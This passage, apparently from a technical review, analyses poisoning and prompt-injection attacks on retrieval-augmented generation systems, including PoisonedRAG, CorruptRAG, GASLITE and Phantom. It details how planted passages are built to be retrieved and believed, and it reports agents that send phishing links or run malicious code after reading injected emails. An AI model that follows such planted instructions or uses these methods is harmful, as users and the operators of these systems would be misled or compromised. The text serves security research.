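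That leaves the topic as the explanation, and a smaller result from Chang and colleagues also supports it. On Natural Questions, they planted a single false passage written for the question, and one token of optimised prefix gave a 50% success rate with Llama-2-7B as the reader. The retriever must therefore have returned the passage for at least about half of the questions. The generic instruction reached the top five for only 7% of Natural Questions, even with three tokens of prefix. The false passage must have been much closer to the entry threshold before any prefix was added, unless a different retriever caused the difference. That is possible because Chang and colleagues ran the false-passage test in the setting of the earlier attack.

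The experiments therefore support a narrower claim than the one Chang and colleagues make. Off-topic text, whether gibberish or a fluent instruction, is hardly ever retrieved unaided, but on-topic falsehoods often are, at a rate that varies widely between question sets. These falsehoods are more worrying for someone defending a system that answers factual questions, because writing them takes no knowledge of the retriever and no optimisation.

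### Better counting, same retriever

Later papers have improved on the measurements of 2024. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tests a single planted passage for each of 100 questions per dataset and reports recall separately from attack success, which gives the retrieval rate directly. Each experiment ran ten times, which reduces the noise from the system's randomness but not the uncertainty from using only 100 questions.

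*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses a common set of 100 target questions for each category of attack, because earlier papers chose their own questions, which made their attacks hard to compare. It includes only questions for which the unattacked system does not give the target answer, which removes most of the background rate.

Both papers use GPT-4o-mini as the reader, which is newer than PaLM 2, but their default retriever is still Contriever, as it was in 2024. Tests in this default configuration would not show whether newer embedding models treat on-topic falsehoods differently.

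Even with separate counts, an experiment may not show how well a defense works. In *SearchInject*, Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) built a filter that decides whether a page with a possible injection may enter the reader's context, and tested it on 300 queries from SciFact, a set of scientific claims. In a separate follow-up with 104 cases, they confirmed that the filter removed pages from the context, but found no confirmed case in which an injection had taken over the reader, even without the filter. They say they therefore can't estimate how much the filter reduces attack success.

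### When the experimenter does the retrieving

Many tests of prompt injection skip retrieval altogether. Chang and colleagues describe several ways in which this happens:

- The malicious text is in the user's latest email, and the user asks the assistant to act on the latest email. They give AgentDojo, a test environment for AI agents, as an example.
- A tool always returns the malicious item, whatever the agent asks it for.
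- The collection contains only the malicious text. A retriever that returns five passages from a collection of five or fewer returns all of them.
- The user's question contains special trigger words that the attacker has optimised in advance, or the attacker has tampered with the retriever's training.

They object that such tests blur the distinction between an attacker who talks to the model directly and one who has to wait for the system to retrieve a document. The objection is fair if someone treats the resulting success rate as the risk to a deployed system, because that risk also depends on how often the system retrieves the document, which nobody measured.

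These tests are still appropriate for some purposes. An experimenter who wants to compare how easily two readers are misled, or to test whether a defence makes a reader ignore instructions in documents, should use the same documents in each condition. The tests also match how some users work, since they point their assistant at a particular document. If someone asks for a summary of a web page, an instruction on that page reaches the reader without having to outrank other documents.

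Chang and colleagues also checked how well tests with the text already in context predict results in a full system. They set up an email assistant on the Enron corpus, a public archive of company emails, and used the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to generate ten frequently asked questions from one user's email history. In one attack, a malicious email tried to make the assistant send out a phishing link. When the email was already in its context, GPT-4o complied 77% of the time. When the assistant had to search for the email, and the email began with the user's question, it retrieved it 56% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives 43%, and the measured success rate was 38%. For GPT-4o-mini, the same calculation gives 55%, and the measured rate was 51%. Each figure comes from ten questions run five times, so differences of this size mean little.

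In other cases the prediction failed, and some attacks succeeded more often when the text had to be retrieved, so the in-context rate is not an upper limit. GPT-4o-mini ran malicious code in 4% of runs with the text already in context, and in up to 26% when it had to retrieve the email first. In a system of several cooperating agents, GPT-4o's rate rose from 58% to as much as 80%. The emails that had to be retrieved contained extra text to help the retriever find them, and other emails were retrieved with them. Either difference may have made the instruction look more like part of the task. An in-context test measures the success rate for one exact text in one exact setting, so the result may not hold once an attacker changes the text to suit the retriever.

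## Why is being fetched not enough?

A retriever-only attack optimises a passage to rank highly, without accounting for how the reader, the language model that answers the question, will use it. *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) introduced an attack of this kind that later papers often use as a baseline. Against some retrievers, it gets passages retrieved even for questions the attacker has never seen, but it almost never makes a reader give the attacker's chosen answer.

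### One passage for many questions

The attack starts from a sample of n questions. With $q_i$ for the vector of the i-th question and $p(a)$ for the vector of a passage made of the tokens $a$, it looks for

$$\max_a \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i \cdot p(a) \;=\; \max_a \; \bar q \cdot p(a)$$

where $\bar q$ is the average of the question vectors. The two sides are equal because the average of several dot products is the dot product with the average. However many questions the sample holds, the attacker has a single vector to aim at.

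The search begins with an ordinary passage from the corpus and changes one token at a time. It uses the retriever's gradient to estimate which replacements would raise the score most, computes the actual scores for the top candidates, and keeps the best one. To make several passages, it groups questions with similar vectors and writes one passage for each group. This requires white-box access to the retriever and, as *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) notes, a complete training set of questions.

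Zhong and colleagues planted the results among the 2.7 million passages of Natural Questions and counted the unseen questions for which at least one of them reached the top 20:

| Retriever | 1 planted passage | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Contriever, further trained on MS MARCO | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% |

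With 500 planted passages, each of these retrievers returned at least one of them for at least half of the questions. A system that passes only five passages to its reader would presumably return them less often. Passages made for one retriever succeeded for less than 0.5% of questions on a closely related model, and for none on a model from a different family.

Contriever was by far the easiest target. All four retrievers rank by dot product, so a passage with a very long vector can score well even for questions whose vectors point in a rather different direction, and the passages made for Contriever had such vectors. When Zhong and colleagues scaled all passage vectors to the same length, the success rate of the 50 passages fell from 99.4% to 0.0%. Ben-Tov and Sharif also found these unusually long vectors, but leave open why the search finds them more easily in Contriever than in some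 other dot-product models. They warn that Contriever is unrepresentative, which matters because many attack papers use it as their default.

Retrievers that rank by cosine similarity give no credit for length, and this limits how close one passage can come to many questions. If all the question vectors have length 1, a passage's average cosine similarity to them cannot exceed

$$\lVert \bar q \rVert = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\cos(q_i,q_j)}$$

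which is the square root of the questions' average similarity to one another. For a large sample of questions on one topic, with an average similarity of 0.5, the limit is about 0.71. For unrelated questions with an average of 0.05, it is about 0.22. By comparison, a passage needed about 0.64 to reach the top five in the medical collection that Chang and colleagues tested.

Ben-Tov and Sharif's results fit this pattern. They ran a stronger search method of their own, GASLITE, against nine retrievers, using the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO as the corpus. Each planted passage opened with a fixed hostile statement, and the search could change only the text after it. How well it worked depended on what the attacker knew about the questions:

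- If the attacker knew the exact question, a single passage ranked first every time on all nine retrievers.
- If the attacker knew only the topic, such as Harry Potter, ten passages optimised on half of the topic's questions reached the top ten for more than half of the others, on average, with six of the nine retrievers.
- If the questions could be about anything, a single passage achieved nothing with most retrievers, and a hundred passages reached the top ten for only 5% to 20% of questions.

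A better search for texts to plant would not help the attacker much. To test this in the topic attack, Ben-Tov and Sharif replaced each planted text with an ideal vector, the centre of the group of questions it was meant to match. GASLITE's real texts already achieved most of what these vectors did, so an attacker who wants wider coverage mainly needs more passages. Newer embedding models offered little extra protection. Qwen3-Embedding and GTE-ModernBERT were about as vulnerable as the average of the nine models, and Stella, a larger model, was slightly less vulnerable.

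### What the reader makes of the text

The passages of Zhong and colleagues are strings of unrelated words with a few relevant ones mixed in. One optimised for a group of basketball questions included the names of a team and a player. They tested only retrieval, but Zou and colleagues later ran the attack on a full system with five planted passages per question. These passages took between 97% and 100% of the top five places on the three question sets, yet the reader model gave the target answer only 1% to 3% of the time. Planting passages that contained only the question did about as badly.

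The result follows from the objective, which doesn't include the target answer. An attacker who wanted the system to say that Vienna is on the Rhine would get the same passage as one who wanted it to say the Seine. Nothing in the reader's context would then favour either river.

An attack whose passages are fetched but don't produce the target answer can still do damage, because if those passages fill the top five results, the reader gets no clean ones. Zou and colleagues instructed their reader to answer "I don't know" if the context held no answer, so many of the attacked questions probably went unanswered. How many is unknown, because they counted only target answers.

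Zhong and colleagues also tried to add a message to their passages by fixing a slogan about the government and chemtrails at the start of each one and optimising the rest against Contriever. One such passage reached the top 20 for 11.7% of questions, down from 84.2% without the slogan. With ten passages, the figure was 59.6%, down from 98.1%. The drop probably wasn't mainly due to having less text to optimise, because cutting the optimised text by more than half made no clear difference in a separate test on the further-trained Contriever.

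They conclude that a user would see the slogan after two or three searches. That is a reasonable worry for a search engine, where a person looks at the results. In a RAG system, a language model reads the results first, and it may leave out a slogan about chemtrails because it doesn't answer a question about basketball.

Ben-Tov and Sharif's product test shows the same gap between being retrieved and persuading a reader. They invented a phone brand and planted ten optimised advertisements for it, which reached the top ten for 76% of unseen questions from phone buyers. But the advertisement says that the phone deletes its owner's photos. The test didn't include a reader, and one that understood the advertisement would be unlikely to recommend the phone.

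### Why the two conditions conflict

If a retriever uses the same encoder for questions and passages, a passage that only repeats the question has a cosine similarity of 1 to it. Any claim the attacker adds moves the passage's embedding away from the question's.

A simplified model shows when the conflict is serious. Suppose the encoder gave the question and the added text one unit vector each and averaged them. If $c$ is the cosine similarity between the two and both parts have equal weight, the combined passage has a similarity to the question of

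$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

An on-topic falsehood with $c = 0.8$ would lower the similarity only from 1 to 0.95. An off-topic instruction with $c = -0.1$ would lower it to 0.67. Added text is usually longer than the question, and if it had three times the weight, the similarities would be 0.88 and 0.23. Real encoders do not average the two texts this exactly, because each token's vector depends on the surrounding text.

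When Ben-Tov and Sharif appended repeated copies of the question to toxic statements on unrelated subjects, the combined passage reached the top ten for 31% to 96% of questions, depending on the retriever. By contrast, in the black-box attack of Zou and colleagues, where the added text was a falsehood written to answer the question, the retriever returned at least 89% of the passages. The conflict between getting retrieved and delivering the attacker's message is therefore mild for an attacker who wants to give a false answer to one known question, but much harder to avoid for one who wants the same message to appear in answers to many different questions.

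Optimising for the retriever can also make a passage less persuasive. In the white-box attack of Zou and colleagues, the search replaces the readable question at the start of the passage with tokens that score higher. When one of the five passages in the reader's context was planted, the reader gave the target answer 40% of the time on Natural Questions with the optimised version and 48% with the readable question. The rates were 51% and 54% on HotpotQA, and 35% and 44% on MS MARCO. These gaps are small for a sample of 100 questions, and the results are mixed with two or more planted passages. Zou and colleagues suspect that the search slightly damages the meaning of the text.

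### Competing with clean passages

A planted passage that reaches the top-k is usually retrieved alongside other passages. When Zou and colleagues raised the number of planted passages among the five retrieved from one to five, the attack's success rate rose from 54% to 64%, 78%, 88% and 100% on HotpotQA, and from 44% to 65%, 84%, 93% and 99% on MS MARCO. The results on Natural Questions were similar.

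One planted passage among five thus succeeded about half the time, more often than it would if the system simply chose the answer that most passages gave. Many clean passages are about the right subject but don't state the answer, and even without an attack the system answered only 70% to 83% of these questions correctly. A planted passage written to answer the question may therefore be one of only two retrieved passages that state an answer, or the only one.

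A planted text can be retrieved and still fail if a clean passage in the same context gives the correct answer. In an example from Zou and colleagues, the planted text attributed the carol "What Child Is This?" to John Newton, but a clean passage named William Chatterton Dix and the year 1865, and GPT-4 answered Dix. Some planted texts failed because they contained the correct answer themselves. One claimed that chemists had renamed the acetate ion the sulfate ion, and GPT-3.5 picked out the correct name from it.

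*Joint-GCG* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later reported about the same success rate with newer readers. The experiment planted one passage for each of 100 MS MARCO questions, and each passage was the question followed by a falsehood. Before any further optimisation, the further-trained Contriever returned the passage for 98% of the questions, but Llama-3-8B gave the target answer for only 51% and Qwen2-7B for 49%. Another retriever, BGE, returned it for 70%, and the success rates were 31% and 27%. This means that when the passage was retrieved, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B gave the target answer at most 52% and 50% of the time with Contriever, and at most 44% and 39% with BGE.

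The lower conditional rates with BGE could be due to chance or to planted passages ranking lower in the list. Wang and colleagues found that success rose as the planted passage ranked higher, with either five or ten passages in the context. Readers may give more weight to what comes first. Alternatively, a planted passage may rank high when its clean competitors are poor, which would also leave less in the context to contradict it. Moving the same passage up and down an otherwise fixed list would distinguish between these explanations, but the paper describes the experiment too briefly to tell whether it did this.

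Increasing k, the number of passages retrieved, makes a planted passage more likely to be retrieved but less likely to change the answer, because more clean passages appear beside it. The black-box passages of Zou and colleagues nearly always reached the top five, so a larger k could only hurt them. Their success fell once k exceeded the number planted, but it fell slowly. On HotpotQA, five planted passages among 50 retrieved still succeeded for 41% of questions. A moderate increase in k might help an attacker whose plain falsehood often ranks sixth or tenth, though these experiments did not test that.

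### Has the generation condition become harder to meet?

These experiments give no clear sign that newer models are more or less likely to repeat a planted false statement. A single planted passage among clean ones succeeded about half the time with PaLM 2, released in 2023, and with Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, released a year later. In Dahal and Xiong's tests, Llama-3-8B gave the target answer somewhat more often, for 60% to 64% of questions. The corpora and retrievers differed, so the comparison could hide a modest change in either direction.

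Larger readers may resist planted passages better. Wang and colleagues report lower success against GPT-4o than against the two small open models, and optimising passages on those models raised success against GPT-4o by only two percentage points. But a larger reader helps little if every passage it receives is planted. In that situation, the black-box attack of Zou and colleagues succeeded on Natural Questions against all eight readers tested, at rates from 88% to 97%, with 97% against GPT-4.

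Ben-Tov and Sharif's Harry Potter test had a different goal, making answers about him negative, and measured retrieval and persuasion separately. The optimised passages reached GPT-4o-mini's context for 13 of the 20 questions (65%), and 7 answers (35%) turned negative. The passages therefore failed to change the tone in nearly half the cases where the model received them.

Adding a check between retrieval and the answer made the attack less effective. Zou and colleagues tested Self-RAG, which trains the reader to judge the passages it receives, and CRAG, which uses a separate model to score their relevance. On Natural Questions, the black-box attack's success rate fell from 97% to 77% with Self-RAG and 78% with CRAG, although the retriever returned just as many planted passages. Part of the fall with Self-RAG may come from its different reader. Zou and colleagues attribute the remaining successes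 to the relevance of the planted passages, since relevance is what these systems check for.

It may be harder to make a reader model follow injected instructions than accept false statements. In some tests, agents fetched a planted email but rarely followed its instructions. Developers can train a model to ignore commands in retrieved documents, but not to ignore factual claims, because a RAG system depends on the model accepting them.

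All the readers in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, and none was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Such a model could compare the passages and detect that one disagrees with the rest. That would help with the carol, where a clean passage gave the right name, but much less with an obscure question for which the attacker wrote the only relevant page, as probably happened with the invented hot-dog-eating championship.

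## How do attacks build a passage that is both fetched and believed?

Attackers usually split the job in two. They write one fragment that carries the false claim or the instruction, write another whose purpose is to get the passage retrieved, and plant the two as a single text. With $I$ for the fragment aimed at the reader, $S$ for the fragment aimed at the retriever, and $\oplus$ for joining texts end to end, the planted passage is

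$$P = S \oplus I$$

The split makes each fragment easier to write, but $I$ can still lower the similarity that $S$ provides, and a garbled $S$ can make $I$ less convincing.

### PoisonedRAG

Zou and colleagues first have GPT-4 write $I$, then test it on a language model and have GPT-4 write another version if the model doesn't give the target answer. This took between 1.2 and 2.7 queries per text on average, depending on the question set. The attacker doesn't need a strong model for this step. When Llama-2-7B wrote $I$ with two examples to imitate, the black-box attack still succeeded for 92% of questions on Natural Questions, 96% on HotpotQA and 79% on MS MARCO.

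Once $I$ is settled, the white-box attacker looks for the $S$ that solves

$$S = \arg\max_{S'} \; \mathrm{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\; f_T(S' \oplus I)\big)$$

where $f_Q$ is the encoder for questions and $f_T$ the encoder for passages. Only $S'$ changes during the search, while $I$ stays fixed. The score is the similarity of the whole passage to the question, because that is what the retriever will compare with the clean passages. The best $S$ therefore depends on $I$, and one that works well in front of one falsehood may do worse in front of another. The search starts from the question itself and swaps tokens using the retriever's gradient, much as in the attack of Zhong and colleagues.

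A black-box attacker can't compute this score, so Zou and colleagues set $S = Q$ and put the question in front of the falsehood. They reason that this raises the similarity without weakening the false claim. Putting the question after the falsehood instead changed the black-box success rate by at most three percentage points on each question set.

The shortcut had a 97% success rate on Natural Questions in 2024, with five passages per question planted among 2.7 million. When Zou and colleagues repeated the test on the December 2018 Wikipedia snapshot, which has 21 million passages, the rate fell only to 95%. On the same snapshot, it was 100% for HotpotQA questions and 94% for MS MARCO questions.

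For the MS MARCO questions, the share of planted passages that reached the top five rose from 89% on the original corpus to 95% on Wikipedia, even though Wikipedia supplied 21 million competing passages and the original corpus only 8.8 million. The questions came from Bing users and the original corpus from web pages, so Wikipedia probably contains fewer close matches for the questions.

White-box access to the retriever helped surprisingly little. Averaged over the eight readers in the paper, the success rates were:

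| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box (the question as $S$) | 94% | 97% | 91% |
| White-box (optimised $S$) | 97% | 96% | 89% |

The optimised white-box passages were retrieved at least as often as the black-box passages on all three sets, but the black-box passages were already retrieved so reliably that there was little room for improvement. The white-box advantage in retrieval also depended on how the retriever scored passages. When Zou and colleagues switched from the dot product to cosine similarity, the F1 of the white-box passages on MS MARCO fell from 0.94 to 0.76, while that of the black-box passages rose from 0.89 to 0.93. The search had probably raised the dot product partly by increasing the magnitude of the passage vectors, which cosine similarity ignores.

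### One passage per question

The 97% figure comes from a reader that usually received five planted passages and no clean ones. When only one of the five passages was planted, the attack succeeded about half the time. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* aims to close that gap with CorruptRAG, an attack that plants one passage per question. The paper argues that the earlier attack works only if planted passages outnumber those that support the correct answer. That claim is too strong, but an attacker who can plant only one passage clearly needs a different approach.

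To estimate how many retrieved passages would contradict such a text, the paper used GPT-4o-mini to judge the five clean passages that the retriever returned for each of 50 questions from Natural Questions. For most questions, fewer than three of the five supported the correct answer, and only a few questions had as many as four. A single planted passage may well have to overcome one or two passages that contradict it, but usually not four.

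Like the black-box attack of Zou and colleagues, CorruptRAG includes the question in its passage so that the passage is retrieved. The fragment aimed at the reader is different. It dismisses the correct answer as outdated and presents the target answer as current, because language models tend to favor information that looks recent. In the Vienna example, Zou and colleagues would plant a text that puts the city on the Rhine, which may or may not prevail over a clean passage about the Danube. CorruptRAG would also give the reader a reason to discount the clean passage. Both parts of its fragment are about the question's subject, so they should do little to reduce the passage's chance of being retrieved.

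The attacker has to know the correct answer to be able to discredit it. The paper says this is easy because the attacker can ask the system the question beforehand, although the paper's threat model otherwise gives the attacker no access to the reader. This inconsistency hardly matters for public facts, which anyone can look up. It could matter for a company's private records, where an outsider may have no other way to learn what the clean documents contain.

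The basic version of CorruptRAG uses fixed wording, and its passages work poorly on questions other than the ones they were written for. In the paper's example, a passage planted for a question about which century we live in does not change the system's answer when somebody asks whether we live in the 19th century. In a second version, a language model rewrites the fragment as connected prose, which the attacker tests and regenerates if necessary, as in *PoisonedRAG*. The paper reports that CorruptRAG succeeded more often on three question sets than four earlier attacks did, and that the rewritten version also affects related questions. For those questions, the retriever still has to return a passage that opens with a differently worded question, so the benefit presumably fades as the new question differs more from the original.

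### A retrieval fragment found by search

Both attacks rely on the false text being about the same subject as the question. An instruction to send an email or run a program has no such advantage, and Chang and colleagues designed their attack for this harder case. They keep the attacker's instruction fixed and look for a short string to put in front of it. With $D$ for the instruction, $q$ for the question and $E$ for the embedding model, they maximise

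$$f(x) = \cos\big(E(q),\; E(x \oplus D)\big)$$

over strings $x$ of a fixed number of tokens. This is almost the white-box objective of Zou and colleagues, but with a limit on length and an attacker who sees only the embedding model's outputs.

Chang and colleagues prove that finding a string that beats the entry threshold is NP-hard, even if the attacker knows the threshold. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no efficient method solves every instance of the problem. The proof, in the full version of their paper, uses a toy embedding model that adds up the token vectors. Suppose that token $i$ contributes $(a_i, 0)$, the instruction contributes $(0, s)$ and the question lies at $(s, s)$. The passage then points in the same direction as the question only if the chosen numbers $a_i$ add up to $s$, and finding such a selection is a classic hard problem. This result covers the worst case, but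 an attacker with a real embedding model only needs a string good enough to be retrieved, which may be far from the best one possible.

Chang and colleagues use the cross-entropy method, a standard search technique, to find a fragment that gets the passage retrieved. The method samples random strings, scores each with the embedding model, and makes the tokens in the best-scoring strings more likely in the next round, repeating this until good tokens dominate. It learns a separate set of probabilities for each position in the string and ignores how tokens combine. If each token contributed to the score independently, the search would provably come close to the best string. Real embedding models only approximate this, some better than others. On most of the models tested, a fragment optimised for the start of the passage still worked more than half the time when Chang and colleagues moved it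 elsewhere. On OpenAI's model, moving it 20 tokens into the passage cut retrieval from 80% to almost nothing. The search still worked on that model and cost about $0.21 per target question.

The main test used the 11 BEIR collections in which the retriever never returned the instruction on its own. With a fragment of ten tokens, it returned the passage at these rates, averaged over repeated runs:

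| Collection | Retrieval rate |
|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 74.0% |
| ArguAna | 77.5% |
| TREC-COVID | 87.6% |
| FiQA | 97.8% |
| Natural Questions | 98.6% |
| FEVER | 99.8% |
| HotpotQA, DBPedia, NFCorpus, SciDocs, SciFact | 100% |

The paper's claim of near-100% retrieval therefore holds for eight of the 11 collections. The MS MARCO rate also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 13.6 percentage points. Longer fragments helped on MS MARCO and ArguAna, where about 15 tokens usually raised the rate above 80%. Shorter fragments did much worse, and three-token ones averaged only 28% across all the collections.

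Planted passages also ranked lower on the difficult collections. Each question scored 1 divided by the planted passage's rank, or 0 if the passage missed the top five, and the average score was 0.83 on Natural Questions and 0.40 on ArguAna. A passage that barely makes the top five on ArguAna may also affect the answer less.

The method also worked when the queries were photographs. In a test with MS COCO, a collection of photographs and captions, the system searched 25,000 captions for the best match to each photograph. With a five-token fragment, the planted text ranked first for all 20 photographs tested. Chang and colleagues suggest that this was easy because photographs are not very similar even to their own captions, so the planted text only had to beat a low similarity score.

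### Was repeating the question a fair rival?

Chang and colleagues compare their fragments with Zou and colleagues' shortcut of repeating the question, and conclude that the shortcut barely works. On ArguAna, it got the instruction retrieved for only about 20% of questions. But the comparison seems to have used shortened questions. The paper describes the baseline as the original question placed in front of the instruction, yet plots its results at lengths of 1 to 20 tokens. ArguAna's queries are whole arguments averaging 193 words, so the passage can only have contained a small part of a typical query, presumably its opening. At the shorter lengths, ordinary questions must have lost words too.

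The comparison shows that an optimised fragment gains more similarity from a few tokens than a piece of the question does, but not that the full question would fail. Some of the paper's other results suggest that the full question often works. In the email assistant tests, where the questions were 11 to 20 tokens long, the passage apparently contained the whole question. The assistant retrieved the malicious email every time in four of the five attacks, and 56% to 63% of the time in the fifth, which tried to spread a phishing link. But the competition in that one mailbox may have been weaker than in the BEIR collections, and repeating the query had mixed success with Ben-Tov and Sharif's off-topic statements.

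A fragment optimised for retrieval is most useful to an attacker when the rest of the passage is long and off-topic, or when many clean passages closely match the question. For a short falsehood about the question's subject, copying the question into the passage is nearly always enough to get it retrieved.

### Competition matters more than corpus size

The optimised fragments nearly always worked on FEVER and HotpotQA, which contain more than five million documents each, but worked less often on ArguAna, which has fewer than 100,000. Corpus size therefore doesn't explain where they failed.

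Chang and colleagues looked instead at the entry threshold, which on MS MARCO averaged about 0.75 for questions where the fragment succeeded and 0.82 where it failed. This is better evidence than a comparison between collections, because both groups of questions use the same corpus and therefore the same number of documents.

The result follows partly from the definition of failure. A passage misses the top five because its score is below the threshold, so failures would be more common among questions with high thresholds even if the search reached the same score every time. But the fragment's score might have risen along with the threshold, because a question that many clean passages match closely might also be easier for the search to match. On MS MARCO, the score evidently didn't rise enough to offset the higher threshold.

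The threshold also limits how far an attacker can reuse a fragment. Chang and colleagues took a fragment optimised for one instruction and put it in front of other texts. Their similarity to the question rose in every case, in one from about −0.1 to 0.76. That score would comfortably beat the average threshold of 0.64 on NFCorpus, but on MS MARCO it would barely pass a threshold of 0.75 and would fail against one of 0.82.

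### Transfer between embedding models

In the eight-model test on finance questions from FiQA, fragments nearly always worked on the embedding model they were made for, but their success on other models varied widely.

Fragments transferred well within the Qwen family, which supplied four of the eight models. A fragment made for one Qwen model got its passage retrieved on another for 80% to 100% of questions. Transfer outside the family was often much worse. Chang and colleagues report a 10% retrieval rate on OpenAI's model for fragments made with the smallest Qwen model, but their plotted results show 30% for that pair. The plotted rates on OpenAI's model are 10% for fragments made with the largest open Qwen model and zero for those made with Contriever.

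Similarity within a model family is only part of the explanation, however. Fragments made for models outside the Qwen family also worked well on Qwen models, with an average retrieval rate of 81%, compared with 91% for fragments made for other Qwen models. Fragments made for Qwen models reached only 30% to 60% on the three unrelated models other than OpenAI's. The Qwen models seem to be easy targets for almost any fragment, and OpenAI's model seems to be a hard one. If an attacker doesn't know which embedding model a system uses, their success may therefore depend mostly on which model it is.

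These rates are rough. All are multiples of 10%, which suggests that each pair of models was tested on only ten questions. If so, a measured rate of 10% would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 45%. The test also used a single collection, and fragments might transfer less well on collections with higher thresholds than FiQA's.

An attacker who copies the question into the passage doesn't need to guess anything about the embedding model. *PoisonedRAG* tested the same black-box passages with three retrievers, and at least 89% were retrieved in every combination of retriever and question set.

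### What separate construction leaves unsolved

With these methods, an attacker who knows the question can usually get a passage retrieved. Changing the answer is another matter, as an experiment in the full version of Chang and colleagues' paper shows. They planted one false passage per question, with Contriever as the retriever and Llama-2-7B as the reader, and measured retrieval and success separately:

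| Planted text | Natural Questions: retrieved | success | MS MARCO: retrieved | success | HotpotQA: retrieved | success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehood alone | 56% | 31% | 46% | 32% | 100% | 66% |
| Question and falsehood | 99% | 58% | 97% | 61% | 100% | 64% |
| Five-token fragment and falsehood | 100% | 54% | 99% | 46% | 100% | 61% |

On Natural Questions and MS MARCO, adding the question to the falsehood nearly doubled the success rate, almost entirely because the passage was retrieved more often. About 40% of the attacks still failed even though the reader model received the planted passage nearly every time, so retrieving it more often could not have helped much. On HotpotQA, the falsehood was always retrieved on its own, and adding either kind of retrieval fragment brought no improvement.

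The choice of retrieval fragment may also affect the reader. On MS MARCO, the optimised fragment was retrieved as often as the question but succeeded 15 percentage points less often. Fragments of three and four tokens were retrieved 96% of the time but succeeded 52% and 54% of the time, also less often than the question. These gaps could be due to chance if the test used about 100 questions, but they are consistent with what Zou and colleagues suspected, that a readable question helps persuade the reader. The email tests also suggest this. When the passage that spread a phishing link began with an optimised fragment, the assistant retrieved it every time and GPT-4o sent the link in 66% of runs. Also adding the user's question raised this to 84%, even though the passage was already retrieved every time.

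The success of injected instructions depended even more on the language model that read them. In Chang and colleagues' tests on HotpotQA, the retriever always returned the instruction to answer "Yes", but the success rate ranged from about 10% to 80% across language models. These results are much more uneven than the paper suggests when it concludes that nearly any language model can be reliably hijacked once the text is in the top-k.

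An attacker who builds the fragments one after the other can miss the best combination, because they choose $I$ for its effect on the reader and only then find the best $S$ for it. Suppose one false text misleads the reader 90% of the time when retrieved, but even with its best $S$ the retriever returns it for only 50% of questions. Another misleads the reader 80% of the time when retrieved, and with its best $S$ the retriever returns it for 80% of questions. The attacker picks the first text and succeeds 45% of the time, when the second would have succeeded 64% of the time.

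Zou and colleagues also describe a variant that changes $I$, replacing words in both fragments with synonyms, which limits the change in meaning. Its objective still contains only similarity to the question. It can make a false text easier to retrieve, but it doesn't measure whether a change makes the reader more or less likely to give the target answer. To account for both, the search would have to score each change for its effect on the retriever and the reader together.

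## What does optimising for retriever and reader together add?

An attacker who writes the two fragments of a passage one after the other can't weigh a gain in one condition against a loss in the other. A joint objective does this by putting both in a single loss. With $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reader}}$ for the reader's loss, $s(q,p)$ for the passage's similarity to the question, and a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the attacker minimises

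$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{joint}}(p) = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reader}}(p) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ret}}(p), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ret}}(p) = -s(q,p)$$

Adding the retriever and reader losses makes sense because the probability of success is a product, Pr(fetched) × Pr(target answer | fetched), and its negative logarithm is a sum with one term for each condition. The reader's loss is already a negative log-probability. For the retrieval term, the attacker uses the similarity score instead, because the top-k cut-off provides no useful gradient for the search.

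That substitution leaves the two terms in different units. Suppose the entry threshold is 0.77 and the planted passage scores 0.79. One token swap would raise the probability of the target answer from 50% to 60% but lower the similarity to 0.76. The reader's loss falls by 0.18 and the retrieval loss rises by 0.03. With α = 0.5, the joint loss falls, so the search accepts the swap and the passage drops out of the top-k. With α = 0.9, the joint loss rises slightly and the search rejects the swap. But it would also reject the same swap for a passage that scored 0.85, which would still be above the threshold at 0.82. The best weight therefore depends on the passage's margin above the threshold, which changes during the search.

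### One stage after the other

*Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024) optimises for the retriever first and the reader second, which avoids having to choose a weight. The attacker doesn't know the question, so they pick a trigger, a word or name such as "netflix" that users are likely to type, and plant one passage that the retriever should return only for queries containing it. The attacker writes the passage to make the reader refuse to answer, express hostility towards the subject, or reveal the other retrieved passages.

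For the retrieval stage, they take n queries $q_j$ without the trigger $t$, append the trigger to each, and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ret}}(p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[s(q_j,\,p) - s(q_j \oplus t,\,p)\big]$$

If similarity is a dot product, this is the same as maximising $p \cdot \delta$, where $\delta$ is the average change that the trigger makes to a query's vector. A trigger that moves different queries in different directions has a small $\delta$, so the attacker can gain little from the choice of $p$.

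Chaudhari and colleagues make a similar point about which triggers can work at all. There must be some vector $v$ that beats the entry threshold for every query with the trigger and misses it for every query without:

$$q \cdot v > s_{(k)}(q) \ \text{ with the trigger}, \qquad q \cdot v < s_{(k)}(q) \ \text{ without it}$$

In a test of 198 triggers, a simple measure, the distance between the average vectors of queries with and without the trigger, predicted reasonably well which ones would work. For three triggers that worked after optimisation, a passage that merely repeated the trigger word never reached the top five.

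The finished passage combines a string for the retriever, a string for the reader, and a command in plain English. In the first stage, the attacker optimises the passage for retrieval without the reader string, which doesn't exist yet. In the second stage, the attacker adjusts the reader string to lower the reader's loss, using contexts that always include the planted passage.

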